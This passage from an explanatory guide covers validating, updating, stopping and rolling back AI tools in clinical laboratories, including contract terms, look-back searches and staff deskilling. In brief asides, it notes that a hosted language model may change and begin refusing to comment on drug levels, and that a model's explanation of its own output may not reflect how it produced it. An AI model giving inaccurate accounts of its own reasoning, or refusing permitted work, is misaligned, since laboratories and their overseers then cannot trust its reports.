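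Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, call this gradual loss "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, in which each new drug may be slightly worse than the last and still count as good enough. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that limited the number of bad approvals over the whole series of updates reduced it without blocking many useful changes. The simulations used a stable patient population, so they show how the loss can happen but not how often it does in hospitals.

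US law has a related safeguard when a company seeks clearance by comparing a new device with one that has a change control plan: the FDA bases the comparison on the version it cleared before any changes were made under the plan.

The example laboratory should likewise keep the original version as its baseline. It can raise the baseline after a clear improvement but should never lower it. It should also keep the pass mark of 85% sensitivity from local validation, although a single test is not very reliable. A version with a true sensitivity of 84% would pass on 200 contaminated panels about four times in ten. Comparing versions on the same panels, and adding newly confirmed contaminated panels to the set each year, makes a worse version less likely to pass by luck.

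Adding panels also keeps the test set relevant. If the hospital changes its drip fluids, a test set from 2026 will no longer resemble the laboratory's work in 2029. The model's original version has to score the new panels too, so the laboratory needs a working copy of it as well as a record of its old scores.

### When a better version makes the team worse

Staff learn where a tool tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge misleading. Suppose the old version raises 100 wrong flags per 10,000 sound panels, nearly all of them on patients with diabetic ketoacidosis. Technologists know this and correctly clear 90. The new version raises only 80 wrong flags, but they are on patients recovering from surgery, for whom staff have learned to trust the tool, so they clear only 40. The new version makes fewer errors, but staff now act on 40 wrong flags instead of 10.

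Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They found that an update that made an AI system more accurate could worsen the decisions of people who had learned to work with the earlier version. They also retrained models for three other tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, and found that ordinary training methods did not preserve the old model's correct answers. Their measure of compatibility is:

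compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

They proposed a training method that penalises new mistakes more heavily than old ones, with some loss of overall accuracy. A laboratory can't retrain a bought tool this way, but it can ask the seller for the compatibility score. It should also ask for a separate score for rare faults such as contamination. In the 14,000-panel example, compatibility is 99.6% across all panels but only 94% for contaminated ones, because the new version catches 59 of the 63 that the old one caught.

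The laboratory could also prepare its staff before the switch by having each technologist review 20 cases where the two versions disagreed, chosen to show where the new version makes mistakes that the old one did not. For the first few weeks after the switch, the supervisor should compare overrides in each patient group with those from before the update.

Bansal's experiment used online workers on an artificial task, so the size of the effect in a laboratory is unknown. But reviewing 20 cases takes a technologist less than an hour, and staff need to know about the update anyway.

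### When the old model shapes the new model's labels

Developers usually retrain a model on recent results that staff have verified. Once the model is in use, staff often see its answer before they verify a result, so its mistakes can enter the data that developers treat as correct.

Mayo Clinic staff found this problem when they retrained a tool already in clinical use, and they describe it in *Discovery of an Artificial Intelligence Label Feedback Loop* (Day, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2026). The tool is very probably Mayo's kidney stone test, because Patrick Day and Paul Jannetto, who led the work on that test, are among the paper's authors. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad's summary of the paper, the model had influenced how people classified cases, those classifications became part of the retraining data, and this affected the updated model's apparent performance. The summary does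 not give the size or direction of the effect.

Suppose the old model misreads 100 of 1,000 spectra. Technologists see its readings, correct 60 of the mistakes and accept the other 40, so the records contain 40 wrong answers that match the old model's. A new model misreads only 50 spectra, none of them among those 40.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 94% |
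| New model | 95% | 91% |

A laboratory that scores both models against these records will count 40 of the old model's mistakes as correct and the new model's correct answers on the same spectra as mistakes. If it trusted those scores, it would reject the better model. A new model that learned from these records could also repeat the 40 mistakes and seem more accurate than it is.

Automatic release, which Mayo uses for its easier stones, makes this worse. If nobody reads a result, the only label on record is the tool's own answer, and a model will score well when it is graded against its own answers.

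A tool can also remove useful cases from the data, as when doctors prevent the low blood pressure that a model predicted (*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*). *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such data may remove the signals that made it useful.

When the contamination tool correctly flags a panel, a technologist often cancels the panel and asks for new blood. If the database keeps only completed panels, it loses the contaminated panels that the tool caught but keeps the ones that the tool missed, labelled as sound. A new model trained on those data would learn to classify contaminated panels as sound.

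Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad conclude that laboratories may need independent, human-reviewed data to judge later versions fairly. The example laboratory could ask reviewers to label 100 panels a month without seeing the tool's output, and never use those panels for training. It should keep cancelled panels and record with every label whether the person who assigned it had seen the tool's answer first. It should also ask the seller how it obtained the labels for a new version, since a seller that trains on customers' verified results has the same problem on a larger scale.

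### Hosted language models

A hosted language model runs on the provider's computers, and the laboratory sends it text over the internet. Laboratories have mostly tested these models for explaining results or drafting comments. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad point out that the provider may change the model, its training or its safety mechanisms, after which the same request may get a different answer.

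Some changes come from the laboratory itself. The answer depends on the prompt, which is the instruction sent with each report, and on settings such as temperature, which controls how much the wording varies. If the software looks up local documents before it answers, a revised reference range in one of them can change a comment even though the model stays the same. The laboratory should also assign version numbers to the prompt, settings and documents.

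The review describes a study in which D'Urso and colleagues tested one such system on 100 reports from three Italian laboratories. Reviewers found no technical errors or invented facts. By the rule of three, up to 3% of reports could still contain an error. In a preliminary comparison on 25 reports, accuracy was 100% with Claude 3 Opus, 93.2% with GPT-4 and 91.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

That is too few reports to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced all three. A laboratory that had validated the best of them would now have to validate its replacement. The replacement may well be better on average, but the laboratory wrote and tested its prompt for the old model.

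Old and new language models are harder to compare than two versions of a contamination tool, because the same model can answer the same request differently each time. The example laboratory could take 100 stored reports, run each three times on both versions, and check the comments against a fixed list of errors:

- a wrong value or unit
- a critical result that the comment leaves out
- a fact that is not in the report
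- advice that goes beyond the approved wording

At two minutes each, checking the 600 comments would take 20 hours. Running the same ten reports through the model each morning would be enough to catch a gross change, such as a model that starts refusing to comment on drug levels. Asking the model what has changed will not help because, according to the review, a language model's explanation of its output may not describe how it produced that output.

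### Terms to ask for in the contract

A laboratory can follow the update procedure only if the seller gives it enough time and access. At the example laboratory, running the stored cases and reviewing the disagreements would take about two weeks, the silent run another two, and training and the director's approval one more. The whole procedure would take at least five weeks, so the contract should require at least 60 days' notice.

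Spies told Albert that buyers should ask how they can monitor a tool in real time, how the seller manages changes, and how the seller will help the laboratory validate the tool. The table restates these questions as contract terms. The last column describes common practice among hosted services, but individual contracts differ.

| Term | What to ask for | What a hosted service often refuses |
|---|---|---|
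| Notice | 60 days for any change that could alter the output, including thresholds and preprocessing; immediate notice of urgent security repairs | Notice of changes to safety filters or supporting software |
| Version identifier | One number for the whole combination of model, threshold and software, saved with every result | An identifier for anything beyond the model's name and date |
| Delayed adoption | The right to stay on the current version until the laboratory has finished testing | Any delay beyond the date on which the provider retires the version |
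| Access to the old version | Both versions available side by side for testing, and the old one ready to reinstall for a year after the switch | Any access after retirement, or a copy of the model |

A company that runs one shared copy of its software for all customers has a practical reason to refuse long delays to updates, since each old version needs maintenance and security fixes. It may still agree to open a test site with the new version 60 days before the switch. No company should have to keep supplying a version it has withdrawn for safety reasons, so the contract should make an exception for recalls and require the company to explain them.

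Large providers of language models commonly let business customers select a dated version, and they publish the date when it will stop working. This gives a laboratory time to test the replacement, but the laboratory can't postpone the change indefinitely. Consumer chatbots offer less control because the provider can change the model at any time without changing the product name. A laboratory should not use one for work that depends on a validated version.

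A laboratory that needs permanent access to one version of a model can use an open-weight model, which anyone may download, and run it on its own computers. It then has to maintain the hardware and software libraries itself, and an update to a library can still change the model's output.

If a seller won't give notice of updates or version identifiers, the laboratory can't tell which version produced a given result. It could still use the tool to check reports after release, or to draft comments that someone reads against the results before they go out. It should not let the tool hold or release results, because an overnight update could affect a full day's reports before anyone knew about it.

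## Switching the tool off and correcting issued reports

If an update fails overnight, the technologist on duty may be the only person who can stop the tool, so the laboratory needs a written procedure that one person can follow at any hour. The laboratory also needs a way to find incorrect reports it has already issued.

### Stopping the tool

Waggoner lists questions for the 2026 conference session on monitoring, including who should make "stop-the-line" decisions. Yousef and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand when staff should escalate a problem and how a tool should behave when it fails, but they have not tested this.

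The senior technologist's authority to stop the example tool without asking anyone should belong to the role, so that it passes to the next person at the end of a shift. If only one technologist works at night, that person has the authority.

An unnecessary stop costs little while the tool only holds results. The tool adds at most 3.5 catches a day to what staff find themselves, so eight hours without it would mean about one more missed panel. The technologist should therefore not have to prove that something is wrong before acting. The steps are:

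1. **Disconnect the output.** The switch should be in the laboratory's own software and work even if the seller's server does not respond.
2. **Deal with panels in progress.** Held panels go to a technologist. If the tool can release results, staff block any that are still waiting to go out. Every affected panel shows "not checked".
3. **Confirm the stop.** Staff send through a test panel that the tool always flags and check that no warning appears.
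4. **Keep the evidence.** The technologist records the time, reason, software version and last specimen number, and tells colleagues to stop discarding specimens.
5. **Start the fallback and tell people.** The bench hears at once, followed by the director, IT and the seller. The next shift gets a written note.

Wards need to know if switching off the tool delays results or if they may have received wrong reports. Under the CLIA rules on eCFR, a laboratory that can't report within its usual times must decide whether to notify anyone based on how urgent each test is.

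### Choosing the fallback

The right fallback depends on the fault. An earlier version of the tool helps only if the newer version caused the problem.

| What went wrong | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new version misses more contamination | Earlier version | The data and patients have not changed |
| The tool holds too many sound panels, cause unknown | Silent run, with the old rules and manual review | Staff can study the scores while reports go out normally |
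| The laboratory information system sends altered data | Silent run until IT repairs the connection | The earlier version would receive the same bad data |
| The tool slows the laboratory information system | Full disconnection and manual work | Even a silent run would keep slowing it |
| The tool releases a contaminated panel | Holding only, or manual work if the flags are also unreliable | The tool may still give useful warnings |

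A tool that has got worse may still be better than no tool. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, it still catches three contaminated panels a day. Switching it off with no replacement would lose those catches, unless staff trust unflagged panels so much that they no longer look for contamination. The example laboratory should restore the earlier version as soon as it can, and meanwhile tell technologists to check unflagged panels more carefully.

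### What to show before a restart

When a control fails, CMS expects the laboratory to find and correct the cause before resuming patient testing. In its guidance to inspectors, CMS also asks for records detailed enough to prevent a recurrence and for later checks that the correction worked. These instructions are for test systems in general, but they suit an AI tool well.

The director should approve the restart only after someone has explained the fault and tested the repair. After a fall in sensitivity, the example laboratory could run 40 spiked specimens and require the tool to flag at least 32. A tool that still had a sensitivity of 60% would pass this test less than one time in 100, while one restored to 90% would fail about one time in 65.

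The repaired tool should then run silently for a week and return to holding on the day shift before it goes back to evenings and nights. If staff can't find the cause, it should stay silent, because a fault that disappears without explanation may return.

### Downtime at a Toronto hospital

CHARTwatch, a hospital early-warning system, is a useful model for planning downtime, although it is not a laboratory tool. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which predicts whether patients on a general medical ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will die or need intensive care. It updates its predictions every hour from patients' ages, vital signs and laboratory results.

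If any of CHARTwatch's programs fails, the project team receives an email. If the hourly data collection fails, CHARTwatch can use data up to three hours old. The team also wrote email templates in advance to tell doctors and nurses when an outage starts and ends, and others for planned maintenance.

The system was down for 52.5 of its first 14,016 hours, so it ran 99.6% of the time. Planned work caused 20 hours of the downtime, and unexpected events, such as network failures, caused the other 32.5.

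A contamination tool can't use three-hour-old data in the same way, because it has to assess a specimen that has just arrived. With the same downtime as CHARTwatch, the example laboratory would leave about 2,200 panels unchecked over 19 months, about 11 of them contaminated. A month at 60% sensitivity would let through 45 extra contaminated panels, so an outage that everyone can see is much less dangerous than a tool that keeps running badly.

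Pou-Prom and colleagues point out that the good-practice principles published by the American, Canadian and British regulators lack guidance on downtime. They suggest listing every way the system could fail and writing a response to each.

### Testing the fallback

A fallback can stop working without anyone noticing. An old version of the software may not run after a security update, or the old rules may use limits that don't suit a new chloride method. The only person who knows how to reinstall the old version may have left.

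Every three months, the example laboratory could run 1,000 stored panels through the earlier version and check that the scores match the originals. It should also send a few test panels through the current connection, because a model that works on stored files may still fail to receive live results. The old rules need less attention while they stay on, since staff see them working every day. The exception is the delta check that the tool overrides when it releases outpatient panels. If nobody has acted on that check's warnings for a year, staff won't know whether its limits are still sensible.

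A drill also tests the people. Pou-Prom and colleagues describe no drills, so how often to hold them is a matter of judgement, but twice a year, with one drill at night, would be a reasonable start. The supervisor asks a technologist to switch off the tool using only the written procedure, and the shift works without it for two hours. Someone records how long the stop took, whether every held panel reached a person, and how many minutes each manual review took. At about 42 panels an hour, a stop that takes 30 minutes instead of one minute lets the tool act on another 20 panels.

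The first drill should take place before go-live, since staff who can't stop the tool on a quiet weekday morning will not be able to stop it at night.

### Real cases of stopping a tool

A published account of a laboratory withdrawing an AI tool would show how long a rollback takes and what people forget. Albert's accounts of the tools at UTMB and Pittsburgh do not describe a withdrawal. The Cleveland radiologists' difficulty in going back to their earlier coronary calcium software is a similar case.

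In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) reports that her endoscopy unit at Stanford spent three months trying a tool for detecting polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp, in 40.1% of examinations with the tool and 41.8% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the unit did not continue with the tool. Withdrawing it was easy because it had done no known harm and left no reports to correct.

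### Finding the affected reports

Suppose an update reduces the example tool's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, and nobody notices for 30 days. The weekly spiked specimens should have exposed this within about two weeks, but staff had skipped them. During those 30 days, the laboratory tested 30,000 panels, of which 150 were contaminated:

extra misses = 150 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 45

The tool missed 60 contaminated panels, 15 of which the old version would also have missed. If neither the old rules nor the technologists caught the other 45, the laboratory reported them as sound because of the update.

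Under CLIA, when control materials fail, the laboratory must evaluate all patient results since the last acceptable run. It is unclear whether spiked specimens for an AI tool count as control materials, but the same starting point makes sense for the look-back. If the last acceptable check was 35 days ago, the laboratory would start with 35,000 panels.

The version number saved with each result shows that the update went live 30 days ago, which removes 5,000 panels from the search. The laboratory then runs the earlier version on the remaining 30,000 and looks for panels that it flags but the faulty version did not. These should include the 45 extra misses, if the earlier version also flags everything the faulty one caught. They will also include some sound panels, because the two versions don't make exactly the same mistakes. If the versions share about 240 of their 300 wrong flags, about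 60 sound panels will be included.

| Search | Panels to review | Hours at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything since the last acceptable check | 35,000 | 3,500 |
| Everything since the update | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged only by the earlier version | about 105 | about 10 |

The review would take one person well over a year without version records and a working copy of the old software, but less than two days with them. If the versions shared none of their wrong flags, staff would have to review about 345 panels, which would take 34 hours.

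A rerun works this well only when the update caused the fault. If a connection had started rounding calcium to whole numbers, the laboratory would need to rerun the original values from the analyser. If the wards had changed to a fluid that the tool recognises poorly, the earlier version would miss the same panels. Staff would then need another search method, such as looking for diluted blood counts from the same draw. That search could also find some of the 15 panels that both versions miss.

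Reviewers should begin with results that could still affect treatment, such as a very high glucose or any result from a patient still in hospital. Only about 40% of patients will have suitable earlier and later panels, so reviewers may be able to confirm about 18 of the 45. For the rest, a clinical biochemist can look at the blood count and call the doctor if the result could have led to dangerous treatment. The biochemist should tell the doctor that the result is doubtful, even if nobody can prove it was wrong.

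### Notifying doctors and correcting reports

Section 493.1291(k) of the CLIA regulations requires the laboratory to notify whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report, even during a silent run. According to the text on eCFR, the laboratory must also notify the person using the result, if that is someone else, and send that person the corrected report. It must keep duplicates of both the original and the corrected report.

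A laboratory has the same duty to correct a report when software caused the mistake, even if the fault came from the seller's update or the patient has gone home.

CLIA has a narrower look-back rule for cervical smears. When a patient has a new finding of cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must review her normal or negative smears from the previous five years, if they are available. If it finds a significant discrepancy that will affect her current care, it must notify her doctor and amend the report. The example laboratory could similarly review a patient's recent panels whenever a doctor reports that a result led to the wrong treatment.

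According to CMS, a correction should show the corrected result, the original marked as incorrect, the date and the initials of the person who made the change. This is straightforward for a misread kidney stone, but the true potassium in a contaminated specimen is unknown. Staff could estimate it with the mixing formula if they knew exactly how much fluid was in the tube, but they seldom do. They should therefore withdraw the affected values in the corrected report, state that intravenous fluid contaminated the specimen, and request a new one if the doctor still needs the test.

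The laboratory also has to mark the old values as invalid in its own system. Otherwise the next delta check, and possibly the AI tool, will compare the patient's new results with contaminated ones, and a valid new panel could look suspicious.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A corrected report can't undo treatment. If a doctor gave insulin because dextrose in the tube raised the measured glucose, the drop in blood sugar may have ended weeks before the laboratory found the error. A call about the correction may still help a patient whose treatment continues. If saline diluted a normal potassium and made it look low, the patient may still be taking potassium tablets. If saline made a high potassium look normal, the patient may need a new test that day.

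The laboratory may also have discarded the specimens by the time it finds a fault. Porter Lab's *Kidney Stone Analysis*, a catalogue entry for a test that Mayo performs, gives a retention time of seven days, although a dried stone stays usable for two years at room temperature. If Mayo discovered that its tool had been faulty for 30 days, it would still have only about a quarter of the affected stones. It could reread any spectra it had saved to correct the tool's misreadings, but this would not reveal that someone had switched two stones. A laboratory could keep specimens longer during the first month after each update, when a hidden fault is most likely.

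Keeping blood longer would help less when drip fluid has contaminated the specimen, because a repeat test would give the same misleading values. A new specimen would not recover the true values from that day, because the patient's condition will have changed by the time the laboratory asks for one.

The tool's effect on training data also remains after staff switch it off. Pou-Prom and colleagues face this problem with CHARTwatch and are exploring substitute labels that would still mark patients as high risk when treatment prevented their decline. The example laboratory can't recreate the judgements its staff would have made without the tool, but it can record in its database when each version was in use. Developers can then leave out a month of faulty flags, or at least test whether including them makes a new model worse.

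### Whether staff can still do the work

Staff may have lost some skill by the time they need it again. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou summarises. Four Polish centres introduced a tool that highlights possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

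The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later group had a larger share of men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could have had a large effect. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients were examined without the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the finding an early signal and reports that its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

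A Norwegian trial tested something closer to a rollback. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of a similar tool. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With the tool | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
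| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate decline is still possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

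Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using the tool for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, a laboratory would be most at risk in the first days after a sudden stop. But the two studies also used different tools and counted different things, and searching a moving image for polyps is very different from reading a blood panel.

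The example laboratory can use the quarterly exercise on 20 old panels to measure its own staff, if it holds the first round before go-live and compares only the answers given without flags. With ten technologists, the supervisor will have 200 such answers each time. That is enough to notice a large fall across the team, but the 20 answers from each technologist are too few to judge one person.

### When trainees should get access

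People who learn with a tool from the beginning may never learn to do the work without it. UTMB therefore does not give residents their own accounts for its cancer detection software. Mariangela Gomez, a breast pathologist there, told Albert that the department wants residents to learn to recognise tumours from the tissue, without relying on the software's coloured map. Senior staff still show residents interesting cases in the software. Fellows, who have more training, get access after six months, once the department knows how much they can do without it.

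After an earlier move to digital slides, the department noticed that first-year trainees did not know how to focus a microscope. Everyone now learns on glass slides first, because a resident may later work in a hospital without digital equipment.

UTMB's rule is sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether six months is the right delay. Early access could also help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is weak evidence against UTMB's approach. The example laboratory could have new technologists judge panels without flags until they pass a short test.

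### Staff hours after automatic release stops

Stopping a tool that only flags or holds panels gives staff back the time they spent on its flags. When a tool has been releasing results, the work comes back to people:

extra hours a day = extra results to review × minutes per result ÷ 60

The table uses an assumed time of either one or three minutes per result, which a laboratory should replace with times from its own drills. The first row uses an assumed 30 outpatient panels a day that qualify for release. The last two rows are for a laboratory where a learned model releases 880 of 1,000 reports a day, about the same share as in Zhu and colleagues' system.

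| Tool that stops releasing results | Extra results a day | Hours at one minute | Hours at three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example laboratory's outpatient panels | 30 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mayo's kidney stones | about 100 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Large-scale release, old rules ready | 130 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Large-scale release, no old rules | 880 | 14.7 | 44 |

In the third row, the old rules release 75% of reports, so staff review 250 a day instead of 120. Without those rules, the laboratory would need about six extra technologists a day, assuming each result takes three minutes to review and each technologist can spend seven hours reviewing.

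The daily total also doesn't show how many reports arrive in the busiest hours. If 40% of the 880 reports arrive during an eight-hour day shift, that is 44 an hour. One spare technologist can review 20 an hour, so by the end of the shift about 190 reports would be waiting. Urgent results would have to go first, and some outpatient results would not go out until the next day.

The look-back needs experienced staff at the same time. A laboratory that gives a tool this much authority should keep its old rules up to date and arrange in advance who will come in, or which other laboratory will take some of the work. If it can't do either, it should limit automatic release to the number of results that each shift's staff could review themselves.
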